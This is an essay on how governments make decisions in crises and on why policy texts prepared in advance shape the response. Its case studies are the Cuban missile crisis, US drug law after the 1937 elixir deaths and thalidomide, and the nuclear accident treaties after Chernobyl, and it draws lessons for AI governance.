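# How governments decide in a crisis, and why policy plans prepared in advance matter for AI

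## What a crisis changes in government decisions

In the study of government, a crisis combines three conditions: officials see a serious threat, they must decide quickly, and the facts are uncertain. Rising public debt may be a grave threat, but it usually isn't a crisis because a finance minister can deal with it next year. A burst water main is urgent, but the repair crew knows how to fix it. In a crisis, officials have to act before they fully understand the situation, and a wrong guess could do serious harm.

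Governments often adopt major policies soon after a crisis, including policies that had stalled for years. One explanation, which political scientists and economists have offered in several versions, is that officials have no time to design anything new, so they use something that already exists, such as a contingency plan, a draft bill, or a power from an older law. If so, much of what a government does in an emergency depends on work that people did beforehand, mostly when few others were paying attention.

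The idea has recently gained support among people who work on artificial intelligence. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, argues that binding international agreement on AI is close to impossible today, partly because of rivalry between the United States and China. It argues that a crisis might change that, and that governments should prepare now. How good this advice is depends on the account of crises behind it, which is much older than the AI debate and whose parts come from several fields.

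### What pressure does to officials

Under threat, time pressure and uncertainty, officials tend to weigh fewer options. A few people take over decisions that many people would normally help make, and the organisations beneath them fall back on what they already know how to do. All three changes occurred during the Cuban missile crisis.

On 14 October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy deliberated for about a week with a small group of advisers, the ExCom, and announced a naval blockade of the island on 22 October. The political scientist Graham Allison describes six possible responses in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968) and reports that the ExCom quickly narrowed its options to two, an air strike and a blockade.

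A small group can move fast partly because it bypasses veto points, the stages at which somebody could normally block a decision. Wilkinson and colleagues find this temporary concentration of authority across past crises, but they also find that it speeds up decisions only where others accept the group's authority as legitimate. Where others contest it, the response fragments or stalls.

Allison was mostly interested in the routines. He objected to explaining what a country does as if one rational person had weighed the alternatives and picked the best. In his organisational-process model, a government is a loose collection of large organisations, each looking after its own set of problems. An organisation needs standard operating procedures to get hundreds of people to act together. For anything complicated, such as fighting an enemy unit, it needs a rehearsed cluster of these procedures,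 which Allison calls a program. Each organisation has only a few programs, and in an emergency leaders can choose among them and combine them but can't substantially rewrite them. Allison compares this to American football, where the quarterback calls a play the team has already practised. He argues that in 1914 the Tsar of Russia could order only full mobilisation or none, because his army had no program for a partial one.

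The proposed air strike on Cuba is an example. Most of the ExCom, including Kennedy, at first liked the idea of a "surgical" strike that would destroy little besides the missiles. They left the details to the Air Force, which already had contingency plans for dealing with Fidel Castro, Cuba's leader. Its plan bewildered members of the ExCom. It covered the missile sites, but also storage depots, airports and the artillery batteries facing the American naval base at Guantánamo, and involved as many as five hundred sorties. On 21 October Kennedy asked the Air Force again about a smaller strike, and the commander of its tactical forces told him that he could guarantee no more than ninety percent effectiveness. According to Allison, that answer was not based on careful study. The planners had classed the missiles as "mobile" and concluded that only extensive bombing would work. In the second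 week of the crisis, civilian experts looked again, worked out that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days, and made the surgical strike an option again.

The leaders did not adopt the existing plan, but it made the option they wanted look unavailable in the week when they had to choose. That, together with a moral objection to attacking without warning, left them with the blockade. A plan that an organisation has made for one purpose can prevent a better response to something else, and people who urge governments to prepare should probably worry about this more.

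Allison offers the model's propositions as tendencies that hold "more or less", and he admits that some of his reconstruction is speculative, notably his inference from ships' positions that the Navy never moved its blockade line closer to Cuba as Kennedy had ordered. *Rethinking Allison's Models* (Bendor and Hammond, 1992) examined the models' internal logic and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Barton Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* reviewed the 1999 edition of Allison's book on the crisis and judged that it fails to explain the crisis. A more modest claim still seems safe, that leaders with only days to act will struggle to get an organisation to do something it has never practised, though even that limit loosened in the second week, once somebody had time to question it.

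Allison also noticed that organisations change most after a major crisis. By then the failure is undeniable, outsiders demand something different, and newcomers who want change replace some of the long-serving staff. For a while, the organisation can revise routines that nobody could alter during the emergency.

### How a policy window opens and closes

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the usual starting point for understanding that later period. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis say his framework explains how governments make policy under ambiguity, when people can think about the same problem in more than one way. Kingdon divides the activity around government into three largely independent streams.

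In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should fix. They put up with many conditions for a long time, and it often takes a bad statistic, a failing programme or a disaster to change their minds. The policy stream consists of proposals that civil servants, academics, legislative staff and lobbyists draft, debate and revise, often for years and often with no prospect of adoption. Proposals that look workable, affordable and acceptable tend to survive. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government, organised pressure and the national mood.

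A policy window is the limited period in which a government can adopt a proposal that politics had blocked. It opens when a change in the problem stream or the politics stream makes officials look for an answer. Someone then has to join the streams. Kingdon calls this person or group a policy entrepreneur, who keeps a proposal ready and pushes for it when a window opens. Suppose engineers have spent ten years on a bridge inspection law that no minister wanted. If a bridge collapses and the minister has to announce a response within days, the engineers can supply a written proposal and answer questions about it.

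Somewhat oddly, the solution comes before the demand for it. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that it may have to, because attention often shifts to another problem before anybody has had the chance to consider options from scratch. They add that many windows for policy change open, but most close unused.

Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*, a guide for campaigners, lists several of Kingdon's reasons why policy windows close: the problem seems fixed, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, people decide that the effort isn't making progress, or no single alternative emerges. Because of that last reason, five groups with incompatible drafts may be no better placed than one group with no draft. Wilkinson and colleagues add that interests become entrenched again and new crises arrive.

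Even when a policy window is open, a proposal can get a great deal of attention and still lose the vote. Kingdon was mainly explaining agendas, meaning which subjects officials take seriously at a given time. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful only when officials select one idea over its competitors and formally make it public policy.

### Focusing events

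The political scientist Thomas Birkland has spent decades studying how disasters open policy windows. He took the term "focusing event" from Kingdon. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original definition was too broad and prefers a narrower one, built around sudden and unpredictable events. In this sense, a focusing event is a sudden, visible harm that draws public and official attention to a problem at the same moment. This leaves officials and companies little time to agree on a version of the story or to keep it quiet. A pandemic that spreads over months fits the narrow definition badly, although *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) treats COVID-19 as a prime example.

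Birkland's *After Disaster* examines earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) reports that most such events change which issues dominate the agenda in their field, and that they can mobilize interest groups. Some groups try to widen the issue and others try to contain it, and the outcome depends on the event and on who belongs to the policy community around it. Oil spills, unlike hurricanes, happen in a field where oil companies and environmental groups were already fighting.

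A shock draws attention and starts a dispute over what it meant, but it does not necessarily produce reform. Having a proposal ready is one advantage in that dispute, as are money and votes in the legislature.

### Friedman's claim and Klein's charge

Milton Friedman, the free-market economist, drew practical advice from much the same observation as Kingdon and Birkland. In his introduction to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom*, he wrote that only a crisis, actual or perceived, brings real change, and that when one comes "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should develop alternatives to existing policy and keep them in circulation until they became politically possible.

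Friedman's claim that only a crisis produces real change is surely too strong, since legislatures pass large reforms in calm years too. His other claim, that the content of the change depends on the ideas available at the time, is narrower and more plausible, and it can be checked against cases. *The Klein Doctrine* (Norberg 2008), a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, points to Friedman's own examples: interest in free markets grew as communism failed in China and the Soviet Union, and as the United States and Britain suffered from stagflation (high inflation together with a stagnant economy). These failures lasted for years, so applying Friedman's claims to a short emergency like the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 stretches them a little.

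The Canadian writer Naomi Klein, in *The Shock Doctrine* (2007), treats the same passage as a statement of strategy and denies that free-market policies spread around the world democratically. In an interview with Left Turn, she defined disaster capitalism as using cataclysmic events such as meltdowns, attacks, wars or natural disasters to push through a radical capitalist programme, which usually involves privatisation. According to the publisher's description of the book, a crisis leaves people too disoriented to protect their own interests, and organised groups use that time to pass measures voters would otherwise refuse.

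Norberg replies that Friedman was observing that people change their ways when the old ways fail, not wishing disasters on anyone. Friedman wanted the government to announce its programme for fighting inflation publicly and in detail, because an informed public would adjust more easily. Norberg also disputes Klein's account of Chile and China. He writes that after Chile's 1973 coup, military officers at first ran the economy and resisted the free-market economists. General Pinochet backed the economists only around the time of Friedman's visit in March 1975, when inflation was 340 percent. In China, the killings around Tiananmen Square stalled market reform for years, whereas Klein says they cleared the way for it.

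If Norberg is right about the officers, Klein's timeline for Chile looks wrong. But Norberg's version fits Friedman's sentence fairly well (the old policy fails, and a group has a programme ready), and it doesn't answer Klein's complaint about consent, since Chileans had no vote in either account. Norberg's statistics don't answer that complaint either. On a scale of political rights from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free), the quarter of countries with the most economic freedom average 1.8, and the quarter with the least average 4.4. Free markets and political freedom therefore tend to go together, but an average across countries cannot show how any particular reform was adopted.

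The economist Jeffrey Frankel (2023), in *Naomi Klein's Brand*, takes a different line. He accepts that big policy shifts are easier in a crisis and denies that this favours the right. Franklin Roosevelt used the Great Depression to enact the New Deal. The Obama administration followed the recession of 2007–09 with the Dodd-Frank financial reforms and the Affordable Care Act. George W. Bush used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to launch wars that Frankel thinks the public would not otherwise have supported, and somehow found in them a stronger case for tax cuts as well. One reader objected, beneath the article, that Roosevelt tried one thing after another to see what worked, whereas Klein was describing a programme that its supporters had packaged beforehand. It's a fair objection. Plenty of reforms follow a crisis without anybody having had the text ready, and those cases do nothing for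 the claim about preparation. (Klein's position is also less one-sided than her critics suggest: Klein (2008), in *One Year After the Publication of The Shock Doctrine*, allows that crises can become openings for progressive change too.)

Some of the policies on Frankel's list did not address the cause of the crisis. Health insurance did not cause the recession, and tax rates did not cause the attacks. A policy window opened by one problem also lets governments pass policies on unrelated problems, and nothing in the process selects for proposals that are good or that fit the emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues concede that crises often produce governance of some kind but have not reliably produced good governance.

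The part of Klein's charge that remains is about consent: whether people outside the drafting group had seen and debated the proposal before the crisis, and whether legislators had time to read it. These questions apply to any prepared text, whoever wrote it. A sunset clause, which ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, at least forces legislators to reconsider once the fear has passed.

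### Three kinds of preparation

People use "preparation" for quite different things, and it's easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

A response plan sets out who will do what to contain an emergency that is already under way. The Air Force's plans for Castro and the Navy's blueprint for the blockade were both response plans. Such a plan can fail because nobody consults it, because it fits a different emergency, or because the people it names have never rehearsed it.

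A reform proposal is a draft law, rule or treaty written before a crisis and meant to outlast it. Kingdon's policy stream includes many of them. A reform proposal does not help contain the emergency, and a legislature or treaty conference has to adopt it, so this kind of preparation depends on a policy window.

Standing authority is a legal power that officials already hold and can use without new legislation. Kennedy, for example, needed no new act of Congress to send out the Navy. Sometimes such a power comes with a trigger, a condition that lawmakers set in advance and that starts a planned measure when met. The usual weakness of standing authority is that someone has to be willing to use it, and officials may wait too long for certainty before using a drastic power. It also carries the greatest risk of abuse, because officials don't have to ask a legislature first.

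A government can have one of these without the others. It may have a detailed plan for shutting something down but no official with the legal power to give the order. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend all three kinds for AI, from ready-made treaty texts to technical shutdown protocols. They conclude from past crises that governance works best when it can draw on existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Allison would presumably have agreed, since a plan is of little use in an emergency if no organisation has practised carrying it out.

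### What would count as evidence

Advocates tend to make very strong claims about the value of preparation. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a post by the blogger gabsherm for people concerned about AI risk, claims that proposals written and relationships formed before a crisis almost entirely determine the content of the legislation that follows, though it presents its advice to advocates as a hypothesis.

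Claims like this are easy to make in hindsight, because so many draft bills exist that a determined search will turn up an earlier document resembling almost any new law. Kingdon's framework does little to guard against this, since with some ingenuity one can describe nearly any reform as streams coming together. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, counts the framework's flexibility as a weakness as well as a strength, and complains that most scholars apply it superficially.

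A historical case should therefore meet three conditions before it counts as evidence for the account. First, the prepared text must predate the event, and a dated document should prove this. Second, the text must have shaped what the government adopted or did. Shared wording is good evidence of this, testimony from the drafters is useful, and a general resemblance is weak evidence. Third, there must be a plausible view of what would have happened without the text.

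One of gabsherm's own examples shows how the conditions apply. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up, published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity. Nine months later the SolarWinds hack, a breach of software that many US agencies used, became public, and in 2022 Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents. The recommendations came before the hack, and by gabsherm's account the law drew heavily on them. It is less certain that the law depended on either one. More than a year passed between the hack and the law, which is enough time to draft a bill from nothing. In that period a ransomware attack also shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel line on the East Coast, which could also have prompted the law. Gabsherm also reports that the government implemented roughly 80 percent of the recommendations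 over five years, so the reporting requirement might have passed without SolarWinds.

Several kinds of evidence would count against different versions of this account. If officials improvise a sound response within days without a prepared plan, preparation is less necessary than its advocates think. Having a plan is not enough if officials ignore a detailed one, or if a terrible event produces no law even though a bill is finished and has a willing sponsor. If a reform was about to pass anyway, the crisis only sped it up. None of these cases would refute the weaker claim that having a text ready improves a proposal's chances and influences its content, but enough of them would make that claim uninteresting.

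Prepared plans that failed are harder to find than those that succeeded, because historians write about the laws that passed. Working out what would have happened without a prepared plan is even harder, and always involves some judgement. The best evidence is usually the record of what other options officials had at the time. The plan made little difference if they also had a similar rival draft, but it may have made a great deal of difference if they had a deadline and no other draft.

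## US drug law after the poisonings of 1937 and thalidomide

In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company, a drug maker in Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the southern states wanted sulfanilamide as a liquid. Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections, and until then it had come as a tablet or powder. Massengill's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that it dissolved in diethylene glycol, normally used as antifreeze. The company checked the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". The mixture destroyed the kidneys and killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) states that a few simple animal tests or a look through the medical journals would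 have revealed the danger.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) learned of the deaths from a New York doctor on 14 October. Massengill had already telegraphed more than a thousand salesmen, druggists and doctors to ask for the product back, without mentioning that it was lethal, and the FDA made the company send a stronger message. The agency then assigned nearly all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists to the search. They went through thousands of sales slips, and in South Carolina one of them found a bottle on a dead man's grave, where his family had left it according to custom. The searchers recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had distributed.

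The FDA improvised a good response in a few days, but existing law allowed the search only because Massengill had called its product an "elixir". Under the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, a company could lawfully sell a drug that killed people, provided that the label was accurate and the drug met its stated strength. But an elixir is a solution in alcohol, and Massengill's product contained none, so the FDA could seize it as misbranded. If the company had called it a "solution", Ballentine writes, the agency would have had no authority to recover it.

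### The bill already in Congress

A replacement for the 1906 Act had been before Congress for more than four years. Junod (2018), in *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, traces the effort to a meeting in early 1933 between Rexford Tugwell, an assistant secretary of agriculture, and Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA. The fullest account of what followed is *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* by David Cavers (1939), a law professor who helped draft the original bill and warns readers that he is "a biased judge". The drafters, mostly FDA officials and government lawyers, started in late March 1933. Senator Royal Copeland of New York introduced their text on 12 June and later admitted that he hadn't read all of it.

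Almost every industry that the bill touched fought some part of it. Makers of proprietary medicines (branded remedies sold directly to the public) wanted to stop the FDA from seizing a suspect product in many places at once. Apple growers resisted legal limits on the lead and arsenic that their sprays left on fruit. Newspapers and magazines, which earned part of their income from medicine advertising, mostly ignored the bill or attacked it. The Federal Trade Commission, which already policed advertising, lobbied hard to keep the FDA from sharing that role, and did as much damage to the bill as any company. In June 1936 the House voted 190 to 70 against a compromise that gave the FDA control over advertising that affected health, and the bill failed in that Congress. Copeland started again, and the Senate passed a new version in March 1937. The House had not acted on it when people began to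 die that autumn.

Copeland's bill competed with several weaker ones, which lawyers for the drug and food trades had written and friendly members of Congress had introduced. Cavers thinks there was seldom any doubt that Congress would pass some new law. The question for Copeland and the FDA was which one, and in 1934 Copeland accepted several amendments because he feared that Congress would otherwise turn to a rival bill.

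### What Congress wrote after the deaths

The pending bill already contained many reforms. The FDA's *Part II*, a chapter of the agency's official history, lists what reformers had sought since 1933: quality standards for food, a ban on false claims of cures, coverage of cosmetics and medical devices, clear powers to inspect factories, and control of advertising. The 1933 text also banned any drug that was dangerous when used as the label directed. That clause would have let the FDA seize the elixir for being poisonous, whatever the label called it, but only once the drug was on sale. Cavers concedes that the disaster might well have happened even if Congress had passed one of the earlier bills.

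The drafters had deliberately left out a check before sale. Their task was to strengthen the law within the existing system, in which the FDA looked for violations after products went on sale. Cavers believed that a licensing system, if feasible, would protect consumers much better, but he thought Congress would never have accepted one and doubted that the science was ready.

The deaths led Copeland to introduce a separate short bill within weeks, in the special session of Congress that autumn. It banned the interstate sale of any drug "not generally recognized as safe" unless the company held an official finding that the drug was not unsafe. Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky produced a more complete version, and in 1938 a House committee added Chapman's text to the main bill with minor changes. President Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938. Most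 of it took effect a year later, but the new-drug section applied at once.

Under that section, a company with a new drug had to send the government the drug's safety studies, full composition, manufacturing method and proposed label. The Secretary of Agriculture, whose department then included the FDA, could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or didn't show that the drug was safe. If he did nothing for 60 days, the application took effect automatically, though he could extend the period to 180 days. Nobody had put this duty to show safety before sale in the bill before the poisonings. It is the best-known part of the 1938 Act, and some people now want the same duty for AI models.

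Congress adopted a safety clause that was only weeks or months old, which counts against the claim that governments in a crisis use what is already there. The Senate also passed Copeland's short version on its own in May 1938, without debate, so the safety rule could perhaps have become law without the larger bill. But Copeland and Chapman had both spent years on drug law, and Copeland was in constant contact with the FDA. They could write the missing clause quickly because they already knew exactly where the old Act failed. The rest of the statute, on food, cosmetics, labels and dangerous drugs, came from the prepared text. A Congress starting from nothing in October 1937 is unlikely to have written all of that by the following June.

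### The trouble with the tragedy story

Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, use the 1938 Act to examine what they call the tragedy narrative of regulation. In this narrative, a dramatic event shows the public the harm an unregulated market can do, the public is outraged, and politicians respond with a law. A competing account, capture theory, holds that regulation mainly serves the companies it regulates. Carpenter and Sin say scholars commonly claim that regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals, and they trace the narrative back at least to the political scientists Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs.

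Cavers's account supports the beginning and end of the story much better than the middle. People had heard about the elixir, since newspapers and radio stations carried the warnings and by mid-November both houses of Congress had demanded a report on it. Far fewer people knew about the bill. Five months after it became law, consumer organisations were still writing to the FDA to ask about its progress. The deaths did not overcome the opposition either. In March 1938 Congress left the regulation of food, drug and cosmetic advertising to the Federal Trade Commission, which was the reformers' worst defeat. In June the apple growers' allies in the House passed a provision for court review so obstructive that the Secretary of Agriculture said he would rather keep the 1906 Act, and a conference of both houses had to soften it.

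Earlier drug deaths had also failed to produce a law. Campbell pointed out in 1937 that dinitrophenol, a drug "recklessly placed upon the market" years before, was still blinding and killing people. Its harm was spread over years, while the elixir did its damage in two months, which makes the elixir a focusing event in Birkland's narrow sense. The elixir deaths also came when a bill was waiting and the FDA had a case to make. Reason's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by Carpenter, says officials used the deaths to argue for government licensing of drugs. So the deaths led to the law at least partly because an agency with clear aims made use of them. They explain the new-drug section and probably why the House moved in 1938, but not the Act's provisions on cosmetics.

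### Kefauver, drug prices and thalidomide

The 1938 rule faced a major test in 1960, when the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe, under the name Kevadon. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the FDA. Warsh (2018) stresses that she worked in a team with chemists and other pharmacologists, which later stories about a lone heroine tend to omit. Kelsey found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, and each request delayed the date when the application would otherwise have taken effect. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. It had injured thousands of children abroad but never went on sale in the United States, which Ballentine credits to the new-drug section of the 1938 law.

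Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee had meanwhile been trying to lower drug prices. His antitrust subcommittee began hearings on them in December 1959, and in April 1961 he introduced a bill. Its central clause would have let a company keep its monopoly on a new drug for three years, after which it would have had to license competitors in return for a limited royalty. Another clause restricted patents on slightly altered versions of existing drugs. The bill also required companies to prove that a drug worked. This requirement was also about prices, because doctors who can't tell whether an expensive new drug is better than a cheap old one have no reason to choose the cheap one.

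By the summer of 1962, the bill's patent clauses were unlikely to pass, and in June the leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee weakened much of the rest after a meeting that Kefauver didn't know about. On 15 July the Washington Post reported Kelsey's story on its front page. The Senate unanimously passed a much stronger bill in August, and President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on 10 October.

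The final law kept the requirement that drugs be proven effective, as well as Kefauver's requirements that advertisements to doctors disclose side effects and that labels show a drug's generic name. It replaced his plan to license drug factories with a weaker system of registration and regular inspection. It left out the patent clauses, although Kefauver tried once more on the Senate floor to restore compulsory licensing. The law did very little about the high prices that the hearings had examined.

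### An event that did not match the remedy

Thalidomide was dangerous to a fetus, but it worked well as a sedative, so a rule that drugs must work would not have kept it off the market in Germany or Britain. (The FDA approved it in 1998 for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict controls to prevent its use in pregnancy.) In the United States, the existing safety rule had already kept it off the market. The episode therefore gave almost no support to Kefauver's main idea, that drugs should have to be effective, but without it his bill would probably have passed in a weak form or not at all.

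The case meets the conditions for evidence rather well. Kefauver's text was more than a year older than the news about Kelsey, the committee had been cutting the bill back a few weeks before that news, and the effectiveness requirement became law. The case also shows how loosely Kingdon's streams can be connected. Legislators wanted to vote for something about drugs, and this was the drug bill they had. Neither the effectiveness rule nor the patent clauses had much to do with birth defects. The effectiveness rule probably got through when the patent clauses failed because it could pass for a safety measure. It gave more work to the agency that had just proved its worth, whereas compulsory licensing still looked like an attack on the industry's profits.

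Parts of the 1962 law did fit the thalidomide disaster. The 1938 Act had exempted drugs that qualified experts were still testing, and a Cato Institute essay on drug regulation describes those tests, including those on humans, as practically unsupervised. Richardson-Merrell had used the exemption to give thalidomide to more than a thousand American doctors, and some American children were born with the injuries. In response, Congress gave the FDA oversight of human trials, generally required patients' consent to take part in them, and ended the rule that an application took effect if the agency did not respond. As in 1938, the clauses that best fit the event were mostly late additions to a bill written for other reasons.

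### The effectiveness rule on its merits

Requiring proof that a drug works can be a good rule even though it fits the thalidomide case badly, because a harmless drug can kill a patient who takes it in place of an effective treatment. In 1939 Cavers had given the example of Banbar, an extract of horsetail weed sold to diabetics. Anyone who took it instead of insulin would die, yet a court had acquitted its maker under the old law. The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs that the FDA had let through since 1938 on safety alone. The agency reviewed these drugs with panels of outside scientists and eventually judged about three in ten of some 3,400 products to be ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these for years, which is strong evidence that the market was not weeding them out.

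One objection is that the effectiveness rule was partly redundant. The FDA already considered effectiveness, at least in principle, because no drug is free of risk. George Larrick, then its commissioner, testified in 1964 that a literal reading of "safety" would have taken insulin off the market. But the agency needed to weigh benefits against risks mainly when a drug's risks were serious, so this practice gave little protection against a pill that did nothing.

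The more serious objection is that proving a drug works takes large trials, and patients can die waiting for the results. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman calculated that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half after the amendments, and he argued that the losses outweighed the benefits. Others replied that the fall had begun before 1962 and that other countries saw one too. The way regulators behave lends Peltzman's worry some support. *Drug Kingpin*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that an official who is vaguely uneasy about a new product will tend to delay it, since approving something harmful damages an agency's reputation more than holding back something useful. The thalidomide affair must have strengthened that habit, because it made Kelsey famous for withholding approval. On balance the rule still looks worth having, given how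 many useless drugs the review found. But Congress could have combined it with some pressure on the FDA to decide faster, and nothing about the summer of 1962 encouraged lawmakers to consider that.

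## Nuclear accident treaties after Chernobyl

Congress could pass a law over the drug makers' objections, but a treaty binds only the governments that accept it. After a disaster, the governments that would bear the new duties therefore have to agree to them. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, they agreed within five months.

The Soviet government did not admit the accident until Sweden pressed it, after workers at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant, measured abnormally high radiation on 28 April. On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body in Vienna, called for two agreements, one on warning other countries of a nuclear accident and one on emergency help. Experts from 62 states drafted both between 21 July and 15 August, and the IAEA's member states adopted them on 26 September. The *Convention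 on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) took effect on 27 October, and the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) followed in February 1987. To take effect, each required only three states to agree to be bound, which a state could do by signature alone.

The experts finished drafting the treaties ten days before the Soviet Union presented its accident report at a review meeting in late August. They could finish without the report because a country's duty to warn its neighbours doesn't depend on what made the reactor explode.

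### Why the guidelines were voluntary

Work on such rules had started more than twenty years earlier. The Nordic countries and the IAEA signed an agreement on mutual help in radiation accidents in 1963, and the agency then tried to extend the idea. According to the *IAEA Bulletin* (1986), an expert committee drafted clauses in 1965, and model agreements reached the board in February 1967. That June the agency sent them to member states only as guidance. *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA, 2006) recounts that a treaty among many states seemed unattainable by then.

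The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 revived the effort. In 1982, 44 of the 56 countries that answered an IAEA questionnaire said they might need outside help in a major accident, according to the US Congress's audit office (GAO, 1985). The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed a convention the same year. Other governments saw the benefits but expected negotiations to be slow, so they decided to write advisory rules first, which might later serve as the basis of a treaty. These rules became the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements in Connection with a Nuclear Accident* (1984) and *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

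The worry about time looks odd in hindsight, since the drafting took under four weeks once governments wanted a treaty. Until then, most of them probably had no pressing reason to take on new duties. But the experts who wrote the 1984 guidelines were preparing for an emergency, and wanted a text that an affected country and those helping it could agree on during an accident.

### What the treaties kept and what they lost

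The link between the guidelines and the treaties is unusually well documented. In its request of 21 May, the board told the drafters to take both sets of guidelines into account.

Under the 1985 guidelines, a state should report any actual or potential release that might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The notification convention uses almost the same test and requires most of the same facts, such as the time and nature of the accident, the weather data needed to forecast where the release will go, and monitoring results. It adds the cause, where known. The guidelines were a model for agreements between neighbours, but the convention requires notice to every state that the release may physically affect. It also lets countries use the information they exchange freely unless the sender provides it in confidence, whereas under the guidelines they were to keep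 it confidential.

The convention left out most of the joint planning in the guidelines, which had recommended that neighbours test their communication links frequently, hold exercises, compare their measuring methods and prepare for evacuations across the border. The convention requires a contact point that is always available, but leaves further arrangements to states that want them. If Allison is right about unrehearsed plans, this was a serious loss. The IAEA later restored some of the joint planning, with an operations manual in 1989 and regular international exercises.

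The assistance convention follows its model even more closely, and its preamble mentions the IAEA's work on the guidelines. In both texts, the country that asks for help directs it on its own territory, protects the helpers from lawsuits and lets their equipment in duty-free. Neither text obliges anyone to help, though the convention requires states to answer requests promptly. Some terms are weaker in the convention, which is binding. The guidelines sent any dispute that talks could not settle to arbitration if one side asked, a term that was easy to accept because the guidelines were not binding. The convention lets states opt out of arbitration and of the main clauses on immunity and legal claims.

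### The argument over which accidents count

The drafters argued longest over the scope of the duty to warn. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) contains the record of their final meeting. Experts from Argentina, France, India, Japan and other countries had wanted the duty to cover every nuclear accident that could have effects across a border. The United States accepted a duty for all reactors, including military ones, but until the day before the final meeting its expert had instructions to oppose even an implicit mention of nuclear weapons. The compromise was an extra article under which states "may notify" others of accidents outside the convention's scope. The American, British, Chinese and Soviet experts indicated that their governments would report weapons accidents voluntarily.

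Italy's expert refused to join the consensus on scope. He objected that the government responsible for an accident would itself judge whether the release was likely to cross a border and be significant on the other side. He had proposed, with Austria and Switzerland, that a state also be required to notify others if it took emergency measures to protect its own population. Some experts replied that this went beyond what the board had asked for.

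The Italian objection looks right. The Soviet authorities evacuated Pripyat, the town beside the Chernobyl plant, on 27 April, the day before the alarm at Forsmark. The evacuation alone would have required a warning under the rejected wording, but under the adopted wording a government in the same position could still convince itself for a day or two that the release would not cross its borders. Taking the test from the guidelines let the drafters finish quickly, but it kept the weakness that Chernobyl had exposed.

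The texts clearly predated the accident and shaped the treaties, but it is harder to say what would have happened without them. Diplomats had other models, because European neighbours had already signed many agreements on warning and help. Competent diplomats could also have drafted a duty to notify from scratch in a few weeks. The assistance convention would probably have taken longer, because it included clauses on costs, liability and immunity.

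The IAEA may have mattered more than either text. The Soviet Union was already a member, and its experts had taken part in the 1984 meeting that produced the second set of guidelines. Without the agency, governments would first have had to find a forum with nuclear expertise that both sides in the Cold War trusted.

### Why a treaty on reactor safety took until 1994

Neither 1986 convention set any rules for how to build or run a reactor. Cameron (2009), in *Nuclear Safety After Chernobyl*, calls them a considerable achievement but thinks they reflect states' determination to keep national control of nuclear matters. According to the IAEA's record of the special session that adopted them, Hungary's delegate described the conventions as a first step and reminded the other delegates of a Soviet proposal for a comprehensive international system.

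A treaty on reactor safety took much longer. People had been suggesting one since the 1960s, but the IAEA's members didn't ask for an outline until September 1991. They adopted the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* on 17 June 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl.

Nobody had a draft of the treaty, which may explain part of the time between 1991 and 1994 but not the five years in which governments didn't ask for one. There was plenty of material to build a draft from. When the reactor exploded, the IAEA already had five safety codes for nuclear plants and 55 guides on how to apply them, and it revised the codes in 1988. The guidelines of 1984 and 1985 weren't treaties either, but drafters had turned them into treaties in four weeks.

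Governments' reluctance to give up sovereignty explains those years better. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA point out that air and sea travel had long had binding international safety rules, but a nuclear plant stays in one country, and governments had treated its safety as that country's business. A duty to notify places almost no burden on a government until something goes wrong, while binding safety rules constantly affect the design, licensing and budget of every plant. The collapse of the Soviet Union may have been a third reason, since it made Western governments more anxious about Soviet-built reactors and weakened Moscow's ability to resist outside scrutiny.

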